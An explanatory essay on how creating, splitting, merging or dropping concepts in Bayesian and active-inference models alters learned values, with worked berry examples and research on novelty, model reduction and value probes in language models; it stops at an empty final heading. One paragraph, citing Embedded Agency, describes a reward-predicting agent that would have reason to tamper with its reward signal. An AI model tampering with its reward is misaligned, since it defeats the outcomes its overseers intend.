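# How Creating, Splitting, Merging and Dropping Concepts Changes Learned Values

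## Concepts in a generative model and where values attach

A learning agent is an animal, person or machine that changes how it acts as it gains experience. It usually sorts the things it meets into groups, such as "ripe fruit" or "predator", and uses what it knows about a group to predict what a new member will be like. These groups are its concepts. Much of what the agent learns to seek or avoid also attaches to them. For example, someone who fears dogs will fear an unfamiliar dog before it has done anything.

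As an agent learns, it may add a concept, split one into narrower ones, merge several into one, or stop using one. Statisticians and neuroscientists have worked out in some detail when a learner should make these changes to predict well. Few studies measure both how concepts change and what happens to the values stored under the old ones. What happens to those values is relevant to how phobias persist, how people change their convictions, and whether a machine's aims survive further learning.

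### What a generative model is

A generative model is a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce what an agent observes. Lyons and Gottfried (2026), in *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise*, explain the idea with a blind tasting. The taster observes lemon aromas and sharp acidity, and must infer the wine's identity from them, such as "Chablis from a cool vintage". That identity is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the agent infers and never observes directly.

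The simplest model of this kind gives a joint probability to hidden states *s* and observations *o*, as the product of two factors:

p(o, s) = p(o | s) × p(s)

The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state before any observation. The likelihood, p(o | s), is the probability of an observation given a state. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, p(s | o), the probability of each state after the observation.

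For example, suppose a foraging agent's model contains two kinds of berry, red and blue, with prior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. In the dim light under the bushes, a red berry looks red nine times in ten, and a blue berry looks red three times in ten. When the agent sees a berry that looks red, prior times likelihood is 0.6 for the red kind and 0.1 for the blue kind. Dividing each by their sum, 0.7, gives a posterior of 6/7 for red and 1/7 for blue.

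The sum, 0.7, is the model evidence, which is the probability that the whole model gives to the data. If the agent is also unsure of the model's parameters, the evidence averages over those too. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) write the logarithm of the evidence as accuracy minus complexity, where complexity measures how far the data moved the agent's beliefs from its prior. A model with fifty kinds of berry might fit last summer's berries closely and still have low evidence, because fitting them that closely moves the agent's beliefs so far from its prior.

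In realistic models the sum behind the evidence runs over too many combinations to compute. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, set out the usual way round this. The agent holds an approximate posterior, q(s), and adjusts it to lower a quantity called free energy:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[log p(o | s)]

The first term is complexity. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The second term is accuracy, averaged over q. Free energy never falls below the negative log of the evidence, so lowering it brings the agent's beliefs closer to the exact posterior. In the berry case, the minimum is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. An agent that ignored the berry's red look and kept its beliefs at 2/3 and 1/3 would have a free energy of 0.47. Moving to the exact posterior would lower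 it to the minimum.

A model is hierarchical when some hidden causes generate others. The season might determine which bushes bear fruit, and the bush might determine the kind of berry. In the layered models that Da Costa and colleagues describe, the lower level serves as the higher level's observations.

Concepts are the units that the model's hidden states distinguish. In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that sorts eight animals by size, colour, and wings or gills. Its concept "hawk" is a table column listing how probable each feature is if the animal is a hawk. Learning can adjust the numbers in a column or change which columns the agent uses, which is a form of structure learning. These are models of behaviour, and Lyons and Gottfried say they do not assume that a taster's brain literally computes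 free energy.

### The berry agent and the four changes

Suppose the agent has eaten 20 red berries and 10 blue ones. A sweet berry gives a reward of 12 and a bitter one gives −8, in arbitrary units. Eighteen of the red berries were sweet, so the agent has learned to value "red berry" at their average reward, 10. Half of the blue berries were sweet, so it has learned to value "blue berry" at 2.

The single figure for the red berries covers two different groups. All fifteen glossy berries were sweet, but only three of the five matte ones were. The glossy berries therefore averaged 12 and the matte ones 4, but the agent's model does not use gloss.

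Its concepts can now change in four ways:

- **Creation.** The agent comes across white berries, which neither of its concepts predicts well, and adds "white berry".
- **Split.** It replaces "red berry" with "glossy red berry" and "matte red berry".
- **Merge.** It replaces "red berry" and "blue berry" with "berry".
- **Abandonment.** It discovers that colour depends on sunlight and that the bush determines the taste. It stops sorting by colour and sorts by bush. The berries it used to call red now fall under "streamside berry" and "hilltop berry", mixed with berries it used to call blue.

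Abandonment can look like a split, since several concepts end up covering the old cases. But the products of a split lie wholly inside the old concept, whereas "streamside berry" includes some things the old concept covered and some it didn't.

Real cases are harder to classify. In an example from Lyons and Gottfried, a novice who notices only that some wines smell unpleasant learns to pick out a "barnyard" smell and trace it to *Brettanomyces*, a yeast. One could call this creating a concept or splitting "unpleasant smell". In their clearer example of a merge, a taster stops distinguishing lemon, lime and yuzu and calls them all citrus.

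### Four places where a value can sit

The agent could value "red berry" at 10 under several internal arrangements, and the effect of a conceptual change depends on which one it has.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways of raising model evidence, usually attaches values to observations. The agent has a preference vector, called C, that gives preferred observations a high probability, and it chooses actions that should bring them about. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, identify an agent's beliefs with its posterior over hidden states and its desires with its prior preferences over observations. The theory has no separate reward function, though one can read the log probabilities in C as rewards.

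A berry agent of this type prefers sweet tastes to bitter ones and has no preference about redness. The value of 10 it gives red berries comes from its taste forecast, 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−8). If its concepts change, the forecast changes but its taste preferences stay the same. The animal-sorting agent of Smith and colleagues is protected in the same way, because its preferences cover only the feedback on its reports, ranking a correct specific answer highest and a wrong answer lowest. It could therefore learn four new birds without any entry in C needing revision.

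For this reason, Da Costa and colleagues, in their 2020 synthesis, recommend defining preferences over outcomes rather than hidden states while the set of hidden states is still changing. This is an approximation, because their measure of how far a plan departs from preferred states equals the same measure for outcomes plus a term they assume is close to zero. That assumption fails for an agent that cares which of two states it is in when both produce the same observations. If the "observations" at a higher level of a hierarchical model are concepts inferred at a lower level, splitting or merging those concepts can also affect preferences over them. Not all preferences over outcomes are learned. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a body temperature around 37°C, which they model as a preference that experience cannot update.

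A utility function assigns a number to each state of the world as the agent's model describes it. The essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that most human values have this form. People care about latent things that they infer, such as trees and other people, and hardly at all about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care how these things really are, even when they can't check. For example, someone can want a person who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out. The berry agent's utility likewise depends on the berry's kind, not its look. Its expected utility for a berry that looks red in dim light is 6/7 × 10 + 1/7 × 2, or about 8.9.

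The drawback is that the number has meaning only inside a model that contains the concept. The essay gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that value. Splitting, merging or abandoning concepts can similarly leave any agent with a goal that refers to concepts its new model lacks. Writers on the subject call this an ontological crisis. Creating a concept poses a milder version of the problem, which *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes as extending a utility function from some states of a model to all of them.

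Values can be stored **in the concept's own reward statistics**, a record of the rewards its members brought, such as "20 berries, average 10". The game-playing program *AXIOM* (2025) stores reward this way, and some theories of conditioning work similarly. *The computational nature of memory modification* proposes that an animal infers a new latent cause, a hidden state that explains a set of experiences, when the existing causes predict badly, and that each cause has its own association with the outcome.

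The review *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* explains how creating a new latent cause protects an old value from correction. Suppose a light has reliably preceded a shock, and then the shocks stop. A learner that infers a second latent cause will learn that the light is harmless under that cause, but what it learned under the first cause stays unchanged and can return.

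When an agent splits a concept, by contrast, it can't get the new concepts' values from the old average alone. An agent that stored only "20 berries, average 10" cannot work out that the glossy ones averaged 12 and the matte ones 4. It would need a record of each berry's gloss and value, or it would have to eat more berries.

For these three places one can say fairly exactly what each change does.

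| Where the value sits | Creation | Split | Merge | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Preference stays; forecasts for the new concept start out vague | Preference stays; forecasts can sharpen | Preference stays; forecasts can blur | Preference stays; other concepts supply the forecasts |
| Latent states | New state has no utility yet | Neither new state has a utility of its own | Two old utilities compete for one state | Utility refers to nothing in the model |
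| Reward statistics | New record starts empty; old record survives | Dividing the record requires details of past cases | Records pool and the difference disappears | Record goes with the concept unless the agent kept the cases |

An artificial neural network need not contain a list of concepts with a value beside each. It computes with a very large number of weights, many of which serve several purposes at once. Creating, splitting, merging or dropping a concept can therefore disturb a value, and so can training that leaves the concept itself unchanged.

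Value may be less diffuse than "spread through the weights" suggests, at least in language models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a small separate predictor, to read expected reward from a model's internal activations. It trained the probe to make each step's prediction agree with the next, because a probe fitted directly to the final reward might only learn which questions are easy. The signal was in a small subset of neurons. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a direction in activation space that tracks how well a model is doing. It used 300 synthetic conversations in which a model rewrites a paragraph and has to discover a hidden rule, such as including a metaphor, from the user's approval or disapproval. The axis comes from comparing average activations before and after the word that satisfies the rule. Neither paper shows what happens to the signal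 when the network's concepts change, but researchers could follow a compact signal through training.

### Goals, reward predictions and evaluative responses

"Value" also covers three things. A goal is an outcome that an agent chooses its actions to bring about. A reward prediction is an estimate of future reward, which can turn out to be too high or too low. An evaluative response is a reaction to something, such as fear or an urge to approach. The three usually occur together in the berry agent, which sets out to gather red berries, expects a reward of 10 from each, and moves towards anything red.

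Pursuing a goal and maximizing predicted reward can require different actions when an agent can influence its own reward signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts an agent that learns to predict reward with one that judges outcomes by a utility function. The first agent has a reason to tamper with the signal because tampering leads to high reward, but the second does not, since a corrupted signal doesn't produce the outcomes its utility function ranks highly. The two agents might behave identically until tampering became possible.

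Goals also differ in why they are valued. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes Miriam, who values being vaccinated and being free of flu. A utility function can record both facts, but not that she values the vaccine because it prevents flu. If she came to distinguish vaccines that work from those that don't, only the ones that work should keep their value, but this can't be inferred from the utilities alone.

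Researchers can recover some of this structure from preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two end states with known probabilities. For instance, the good end state might have a 70% chance from one starting state and a 20% chance from the other. The paper tested whether a single assignment of reward to the end states fitted the models' preferences among all four states. The fit was better in more capable models, which suggests that they value some states for what those states lead to.

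Evaluative responses can persist after the goal is gone. When a lever signals food in conditioning experiments, some rats go to where the food arrives (goal-tracking) and others approach the lever itself (sign-tracking). *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* reports that changing the value of the food altered goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. One possible explanation is that reward had formed a direct link from the lever to the approach response, with no representation of the food in between. The review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* similarly distinguishes reward, which guides action according to the animal's current needs, from reinforcement, which builds habits. *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* finds both kinds of learning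 occurring in parallel in people.

Feelings do not reduce to reward predictions either. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* found that modeling people's reported feelings during a reward task required three factors: the reward received, its difference from the reward expected, and a comparison with what might have happened instead. An experiment that tracks fear through skin conductance or pupil dilation therefore provides evidence primarily about evaluative responses. Drawing conclusions about goals from such an experiment, or from a probe that reads expected reward from a neural network, requires a further argument.

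## How a model adds a concept

The berry agent could treat its first white berry as an odd-looking member of a kind it already knows, or as the first member of a new kind. *Structure learning and the growth of knowledge* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates this choice with Marco Polo wondering whether a rhinoceros is a funny-looking unicorn. Learning what unicorns tend to look like is parameter learning, and learning what kinds of animal exist is structure learning.

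A Bayesian learner can treat the structure of its model as one more unknown and apply Bayes' rule to it:

p(structure | data) ∝ p(data | structure) × p(structure)

The first factor on the right is the model evidence, which already penalises needless complexity. The second is a prior over structures, which should favour simple ones but still give some probability to those with concepts that the agent has never needed.

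### Anderson's model and the Chinese restaurant process

In 1991 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a "rational model of categorisation", in which a learner sorts cases into as many clusters as the data warrant. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, place it between prototype theories, in which a learner stores one summary per category, and exemplar theories, in which a learner stores every case. Anderson's learner can end up at either extreme or anywhere between. It treats a category's name as one more feature to predict, like colour or size.

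Anderson's prior turned out to be one that statisticians had found separately and named the Chinese restaurant process. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, describe customers entering a restaurant with endless tables and tending to sit where others already are. If n items are already in groups, and group k holds n_k of them, the next item has these prior probabilities:

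- joining group k: n_k / (n + α)
- starting a new group: α / (n + α)

A larger concentration parameter α produces more groups. Anderson used a "coupling probability" c instead, and the two versions match when α = (1 − c)/c.

Suppose α is 1 and the agent has met only six red berries and three blue ones when it finds the white one. The white berry's appearance has a likelihood of only 0.02 under the red concept and 0.05 under the blue one. Its likelihood under a new group, averaged over the ways a new kind of berry might look, is 0.4.

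| Group | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (6 berries) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Blue (3 berries) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.22 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.60 |

The agent should probably add a concept. If it had already met twenty red berries and ten blue ones, and the likelihoods were unchanged, the new group's posterior probability would be only 0.31, and the blue group's would be highest at 0.38. New groups become rarer as cases accumulate. Gershman and Blei give the expected number of groups after n items as roughly α log n, which is about seven when α is 1 and n is 1,000.

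The prior itself does not depend on the order in which items arrive. The probability of a complete grouping of n items into K groups is

α^K × ∏(n_k − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)]

which contains only the number of groups and their sizes. However, a learner can't score every grouping, since even ten items allow 115,975 of them. Anderson's solution was to put each item in its most probable group on arrival and never reconsider. This makes order matter a great deal. A white berry that arrives tenth founds a concept, while the same berry arriving thirty-first becomes a blue berry for good, and its taste counts towards the value of blue berries.

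Sanborn and colleagues tested a variant called a particle filter, which chooses the group at random in proportion to its posterior probability. It can track one grouping or several in parallel. When it tracks only one, the agent that has met thirty berries would create "white berry" in about three runs out of ten, so two agents with identical experience could end up with different concepts. Both methods did well on a classic experiment in which people learned to classify six items and then rated new ones. After ten rounds of training, predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.95 for Anderson's method and 0.90 for the single-grouping filter.

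A good fit of this kind does not show that people use a restaurant prior. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) starts from different principles and explains the findings of several classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model does.

### Several features per item, and trees of concepts

The restaurant process puts each item in exactly one group, whereas the Indian buffet process lets an item have several features at once, like a diner who takes several dishes. In the version that Gershman presents, the nth item has an existing feature k with probability m_k/n, where m_k is the number of earlier items that have it. The item also has an average of α/n new features. If six of the first nine berries were glossy, the prior probability that the tenth is glossy is 0.6, and with α at 1, it has an average of 0.1 new features.

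What counts as a feature depends on the data. Gershman and Blei cite experiments by Austerweil and Griffiths in which people treated a whole object as one feature when its parts nearly always occurred together, and treated the parts as separate features otherwise.

This matters for values because an agent can value a new combination by adding up the values it has learned for the features. Gershman's example is that someone who likes bananas and likes ice cream should like them even more together. Adding sometimes fails. Animals can learn that each of two signals predicts a reward on its own but that the two together predict none. To learn this, an agent needs a separate concept for the combination.

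*The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (2007) extends the restaurant rule to trees. Each item follows a path down from the root. At each level, it takes an existing branch with probability proportional to the number of earlier items that took it, or opens a new branch with probability proportional to α.

Suppose the agent has met nine berries and five nuts, and α is 1 at every fork. The prior probability that the next item is a new kind of berry is 9/15 × 1/10, or 0.06. The prior probability that it belongs to a new top-level kind, alongside berries and nuts, is 1/15, or about 0.07. These probabilities are nearly equal, but the agent's general knowledge of berries applies to the new concept only in the first case.

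The level at which a model adds a concept can also affect the older concepts. *Social Structure Learning*, by Gershman and Cikara, gives the example of a person who defies a group's stereotype. Their model predicts that an observer will revise the stereotype most if they count the person as an ordinary member, slightly if they place the person in a subgroup, and not at all if they set the person apart as an exception. Gershman and Cikara say the field still lacks a unified theory of how people learn social hierarchies.

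### Split and merge moves

An agent that keeps records of past cases can revise its groupings later. The usual method, Gibbs sampling, removes one item from its group, recalculates the probability that it belongs to each possible group given all the other items, and reassigns it at random according to those probabilities. Over many repetitions, each grouping occurs with a frequency close to its posterior probability.

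A sampler that moves one item at a time is slow to divide a large group. To separate the matte red berries from the glossy ones, it must first create a group with a single matte berry, which may be improbable even when the finished division is probable. Jain and Neal's 2004 sampler instead picks two items at random. If they share a group, it proposes splitting that group so that the two items end up apart; otherwise, it proposes merging their groups. It accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing the posterior probabilities of the groupings before and after, correcting for how likely it is to propose that move and its reverse.

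Of the twenty red berries, all fifteen glossy ones and three of the five matte ones were sweet. Suppose the agent now records gloss and taste for each berry, and initially considers every possible rate of gloss or sweetness equally likely. With α at 1, the restaurant prior makes a single group 58,140 times as probable as this particular division into fifteen and five, but the recorded data are about 14,100 times as probable under the division. The single concept is therefore still about four times as probable as the division, even though the two groups differ in value by 8. With three times as many berries in the same proportions, the division would be about six times as probable as the single concept.

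That result depends on taste. If the agent recorded only gloss, the single concept would lead by 17 to 1 at first and by about 136 to 1 with three times as many berries. So whether an agent splits a concept can depend on whether it includes rewards in the data its concepts must explain.

### Adding a state to an active inference model

Active inference models usually start with a fixed list of hidden states, so designers who want a model to add concepts can include spare states from the start. Da Costa and colleagues describe spare states whose likelihood columns are uninformative at first. When an agent that has seen only birds meets a cat, the states it has already learned predict the cat badly, so a spare state explains it best and learning fills in that state's column. The agent never explicitly decides to add a concept, but it can't learn more new concepts than it has spare states.

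The designers can also let the agent add a state whenever the gain in accuracy outweighs any increase in complexity. Adding a state does not necessarily increase complexity, because each state may stay closer to its prior when there are more of them.

The method in *Supervised structure learning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) compares two models after each observation, using the evidence for each and their prior probabilities. The parent model explains the observation with the most likely existing state, and the augmented model explains it with a new one.

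They tried this on images of handwritten digits. The model was given the digit each image showed but had to discover how many styles of writing each digit came in. It began with one style per digit and assumed there were 128 in all. The prior probability that an image showed a familiar style was the share of the 128 already found, so the prior probability of a new style fell as the model found more styles, regardless of how many images it had processed. After 2,048 images of each digit, most digits had about 50 common styles and many rare ones, while about 16 styles covered most images of "1". The model classified about 96% of 10,000 test images correctly, compared with more than 99% for leading methods.

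An augmented model must pass a second test, based on expected free energy. In the digit task, where the program had no preferences, the added state could not reduce the information the observations provide about the hidden states. For an agent with preferences, the test also favors models that account for the outcomes it prefers. An agent's preferences can therefore influence which concepts it acquires.

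### What value a new concept starts with

These rules determine whether white berries get their own concept, but none of them specifies how much the agent should value a white berry.

To value white berries, an agent whose preferences concern tastes only needs to predict how they taste. Its starting counts supply a prediction, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. Friston and colleagues begin each new column with a count of 1/16 for every outcome. If the berry agent did the same for sweet and bitter, it would consider them equally likely and value a white berry at 2. The value would then depend almost entirely on the first berry it tasted. If that berry were sweet, the count for sweet would rise to 17/16, the predicted chance of sweetness to 17/18 and the value to 10.9. If it were bitter, the value would fall to −6.9.

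An agent that stores rewards with its concepts needs an explicit starting value for each new one. Zero is a common choice, but here it biases the agent against the new berry, because every berry the agent knows has a higher value. If the agent always takes the highest-valued berry within reach, it will ignore white berries whenever there are others, and may never find out how they taste. A fixed novelty bonus leads the agent to try the new berry, and if the starting value was too high, experience lowers it.

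People seem to start out valuing novel things slightly more than familiar ones. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* fitted a learning model to people's choices among pictures that paid money. The best-fitting starting value was £0.41 for novel pictures and £0.37 for pictures that participants had seen beforehand. Novel things also come with uncertainty, which can discourage people from choosing them. In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, participants sought out novel options but avoided more uncertain ones.

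The agent could also **copy the nearest concept**. White berries resemble blue ones slightly more than red ones, so they would start with the blue berries' value of 2. This fits the psychologist Roger Shepard's finding that generalisation falls off roughly exponentially with perceived distance. But "nearest" depends on which resemblances count, and people also transfer preferences by association. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* had participants design a robot, then showed them randomly assigned patterns on the backs of that robot and a second one. Participants preferred new patterns associated with the robot they had designed.

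Finally, the agent could **inherit from the parent concept**. Red berries are sweet 90% of the time and blue ones 50%, so a new kind of berry might be sweet about 70% of the time, which gives a value of 6. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a hierarchical model in which the reward rates of related options vary around a shared mean, b. After C trials of an option, R of them rewarded, the predicted reward rate for a known b is

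(R + ρb) / (C + ρ)

where ρ measures how closely the options cluster around the mean. Before any trials the formula gives b. With b at 0.7 and ρ at 5, a first bitter berry lowers the value from 6 to only 3.7, whereas the agent with starting counts of 1/16 drops to −6.9. In practice the learner doesn't know b and has to infer it from the options it has tried.

Gershman and Niv tested the model on students who played farmers on a series of planets. Most crops tended to yield a reward on fertile planets, and few did on infertile ones. In the first experiment, 14 students rated how likely each crop was to yield a reward. Their ratings for crops they had never planted rose with the average reward from earlier crops on that planet. For planets left out of the fitting, the hierarchical model predicted ratings better than models that started every crop's value at zero or at a fixed bonus. The students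 still distinguished between crops, picking the better of two 68% of the time.

In the second experiment, 15 students chose between a changing crop and a reference crop that paid off half the time. Again, they chose new crops more often on planets where earlier crops had done well. But even where earlier crops had paid off only 20% of the time, they chose new crops more than 40% of the time when those crops first appeared. This suggests that people combine an inherited value with some general optimism about new things.

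Older animal findings fit the same account. Gershman and Niv cite many studies in which animals that had received electric shocks approached new things less. Laboratory rats are also more drawn to novelty than wild rats, whose surroundings are usually more dangerous.

The experiments do not show how people find the parent concept. The students knew when they had reached a new planet and had heard that planets differ in fertility, so they did not have to discover the grouping. The results also do not completely rule out copying from similar concepts. Gershman and Niv note that a model based on stored examples could make the same predictions as theirs, given a suitable measure of similarity. To distinguish the two models, an experimenter would have to fix that measure in advance and offer a new option that resembles something outside its own group.

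All of this evidence concerns reward predictions and the choices or approach responses that may follow from them. An agent can correct a poor starting prediction by eating a few white berries. But their taste is no evidence of how much utility the agent should assign to the berries themselves. An agent that wanted white berries to flourish, however they tasted, could eat a hundred of them without learning whether a utility of 6 was too high.

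## How a model merges or removes concepts

An agent that only adds concepts will end up with some it doesn't need. It may create "white berry" because of one faded blue berry, or fill two spare states with the same kind of bird. Surplus concepts make its predictions worse, because the agent has fewer cases to learn each concept from.

The agent could fit every simpler model to its data and compare the evidence for each, but this is slow and requires keeping the data. *Bayesian model reduction* (Friston, Parr and Zeidman, 2018) reviews a shortcut that needs only the priors and posterior of the model the agent has already fitted.

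### Scoring a simpler model without refitting it

Call the agent's current model the full model. It has parameters θ, such as the share of berries that are white, and a prior over them, P(θ). The reduced model has the same likelihood but a more restrictive prior, P̃(θ), which might fix one parameter at zero or force two to be equal. For data y, Bayes' rule gives one equation for each model:

P(θ | y) × P(y) = P(y | θ) × P(θ)

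P̃(θ | y) × P̃(y) = P(y | θ) × P̃(θ)

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the likelihood, and rearranging gives

P̃(θ | y) × P̃(y) / P(y) = P(θ | y) × P̃(θ) / P(θ)

The last step is to integrate both sides over θ. The reduced posterior integrates to 1, which leaves

P̃(y) / P(y) = ∫ P(θ | y) × [P̃(θ) / P(θ)] dθ

The left side is the ratio of the reduced model's evidence to the full model's. The right side is the ratio of their priors, averaged over the full model's posterior. If the agent has learned nothing, the average is 1. It rises above 1 when the data have moved the agent's beliefs towards the values that the reduced prior allows. The same algebra gives the reduced model's posterior, so an agent that adopts the simpler model doesn't have to refit it. In practice the agent usually has only an approximate posterior, and any errors in it carry over to the result.

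Many of the models in the previous sections learn by counting, and for them the average has a simple form. Let *a* be the prior counts, *A* the posterior counts (the prior counts plus the cases observed) and *ã* the reduced prior's counts. The log of the evidence ratio is then

ln B(A + ã − a) + ln B(a) − ln B(A) − ln B(ã)

B is the multivariate beta function, which is the product of the gamma functions of the individual counts divided by the gamma function of their total. For a positive whole number n, Γ(n) is (n − 1)!. A positive result favours the reduced model.

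Suppose the agent's model has red, blue and white berries, each with a starting count of 1, and the agent then sees 20 red berries, 10 blue ones and no white ones. The posterior counts are 21, 11 and 1. To test whether it can drop the concept "white berry", the agent considers a reduced prior that lowers the concept's starting count to 1/32. The formula gives 2.7, so the evidence favours dropping the concept by about 15 to 1. If the agent had seen one white berry, the evidence would have favoured keeping the concept by about 2 to 1.

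*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) used this kind of test to remove redundant hidden states that an agent had learned by interacting with a physical system. In a simpler demonstration, Friston and colleagues generated points from five clusters and fitted a model with eight. The evidence test removed two of the three surplus clusters. A separate rule removed the third by merging any two clusters less than a fixed distance apart (about 2.4 standard deviations). Such a rule ignores the number of cases, so it would merge two real but similar kinds however strong the evidence that they differed.

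### A merge test for two kinds of berry

The agent can also use evidence to decide whether to merge two concepts. Suppose it sorts berries by where they grow. It has picked ten streamside berries, eight of them glossy, and ten hilltop berries, seven of them glossy. It always knows where it is standing, so its model has to predict gloss but not location. Before picking any berries, it considered every rate of gloss from 0 to 1 equally likely.

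If the concepts are separate, each has its own rate. Averaged over all possible rates, the probability of the streamside record is B(9, 3), or 1/495, and the probability of the hilltop record is B(8, 4), or 1/1,320. The probability of both records is the product, 1/653,400. If there is only one concept, both records share a single rate, with 15 glossy berries out of 20, and their probability is B(16, 6), or 1/325,584. The evidence therefore favours merging by about 2 to 1. The general formula gives the same answer when the reduced prior forces the two rates to be equal.

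Suppose that eight of the streamside berries were sweet but only two of the hilltop ones, and that the model also has to predict taste, which it treats as independent of gloss within each concept. The recorded tastes then have a probability of 1/245,025 with separate concepts and 1/3,879,876 with a single concept. Taste alone favours keeping the concepts separate by about 16 to 1, and taste and gloss together favour it by about 8 to 1.

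At the usual rewards of 12 for sweet and −8 for bitter, streamside berries are worth 8 on average and hilltop berries −4. An agent that modelled only gloss would still merge them, and would give the same value to berries it should seek and berries it should avoid. As with splits, a difference in value affects merging only if the modelled data include reward. AXIOM, for instance, includes reward in the model whose clusters it merges.

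Even then, the protection is limited. The test counts sweet and bitter berries but doesn't include the consequences of eating them, so the odds would be the same if the bitter ones were deadly. Taste also carries no more weight than any other feature. If the model had to predict four features that differed as little as gloss does, they would cancel out the evidence from taste. Unlike a test based on evidence alone, the expected free energy test that Friston and colleagues applied to new states in 2023 takes preferred outcomes into account.

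An agent might also value streamside berries for their own sake, regardless of taste. That utility is not an observation the model has to predict, so it does not affect the evidence for or against a merge.

### What reduction can miss

Friston and colleagues point out that model reduction requires a full model containing all the parameters of every model under consideration. Reduction can therefore undo the creation or splitting of a concept, but it can move an agent from sorting berries by colour to sorting them by bush only if the agent's model already includes both sets of concepts. Reduction can then switch off the colour concepts, but the agent must have acquired the bush concepts in some other way.

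A program also has to choose which groupings to test. Even eight concepts can be grouped in 4,140 ways, so programs often search greedily, repeatedly making the change that raises the evidence most. This can miss a better model that requires two changes at once. Smith and colleagues suggest, as future work, considering pairs of concepts that predict similar features and pooling their counts if the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss of accuracy.

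They did simulate removal. Their agent had room for eight animal concepts. It saw between two and seven kinds of animal, 250 times each, and then tested which concepts it could remove.

| Kinds of animal shown | Runs out of 100 that kept the right number of concepts |
|---|---|
| 7 | 56 |
| 6 | 69 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |

With three kinds of animal, the agent usually kept only two concepts, typically because it had learned a broad one, such as "colourful fish", that ignored size. With two kinds, it always kept four or five because it had learned "bird" and "fish" several times. Each duplicate accounted for some of the cases, so a test based on how often each concept occurred gave little reason to remove any. A merge test might have caught the duplicates. When Smith and colleagues gave the agent the correct features of every animal in advance, reduction found the right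 number of concepts in every run, so most of the errors came from what the agent had learned before reduction.

Reduction can also remove a variable that has a real effect. In another simulation, Friston and colleagues fitted a model with 20 explanatory variables to data that only ten of them had generated. Reduction correctly removed the ten irrelevant variables, but it also removed one relevant variable whose effect was too small to stand out from the noise. Losing that variable does little harm to prediction, but it could matter more to an agent that valued what the variable represented.

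### How much evidence is enough

An agent could merge two concepts as soon as the evidence favours merging, or wait until the evidence is stronger. Researchers measure the difference in log evidence in natural units (nats). The merge based on gloss alone scores only 0.7 nats, while *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 2* (2019) equates 3 nats with odds of 20 to 1, or a posterior probability of 95%.

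Merging early is risky because it limits what the agent can learn next. Once the agent has pooled streamside and hilltop berries, it no longer keeps separate counts of how many are glossy, so its counts will not show a difference between the two kinds even if the next hundred berries would have made one clear.

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) use a threshold of 16 nats, or about nine million to one. Their simulated agent plays a game with three coloured balls, which it can look at only one at a time. It has to choose a colour, and it then learns whether the choice was correct. The correct colour is the left ball's if the centre ball is red, the right ball's if the centre ball is blue, and green if the centre ball is green.

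The agent has a model of everything in the game except the rule that determines which ball to match. The researchers gave it 81 candidate rules, generated by assuming that the colour of one ball determines the match. Without such assumptions, there would have been 2⁴³² candidates. The agent starts with an average of the 81 rules and uses model reduction to update the probability of each as feedback arrives. It adopts the leading rule once the odds for that rule against all the others combined pass 16 nats.

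Until the agent adopts a rule, it guesses freely, because wrong answers are as informative as right ones. After that, it begins to act on a preference for correct answers and a strong aversion to incorrect ones. Choosing the wrong model would therefore misdirect the agent just as its preferences began to guide its actions.

In 64 games, the agent most often found the rule after about 14 trials, but in one game it adopted a wrong rule after only six. The paper says that an agent can "jump to premature conclusions", but that this should be rare if the threshold is high enough. However, if the calculated odds had been exact, a wrong rule would have passed the 16-nat threshold in fewer than one game in 100,000. One failure in 64 suggests that the odds overstated the evidence. A higher threshold would make such errors rarer but would not correct the odds.

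How easily the agent can recover from adopting a wrong rule depends on how firmly it commits to that rule. Friston and colleagues suggest multiplying the adopted rule's counts by a large number, such as 512, so that the agent stops exploring, but this would also make a wrong rule very slow to correct. Keeping the counts low leaves the agent more open to new evidence.

More informative evidence can speed up discovery. When the agent chose actions partly to learn about the rules and the model's parameters, the average time to discovery fell from 28.5 trials to 19.4.

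Such a high threshold is usually impractical for merging. Evidence that two concepts differ grows in proportion to the number of cases, but evidence that they are the same grows much more slowly. If exactly 80% of both streamside and hilltop berries were glossy, the agent would need about 800 of each to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of merging, and more than a hundred trillion of each to reach 16 nats. A threshold that works for choosing between rules with sharply different predictions would stop an agent from merging even identical concepts, unless they matched on many features.

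### Pruning neural networks

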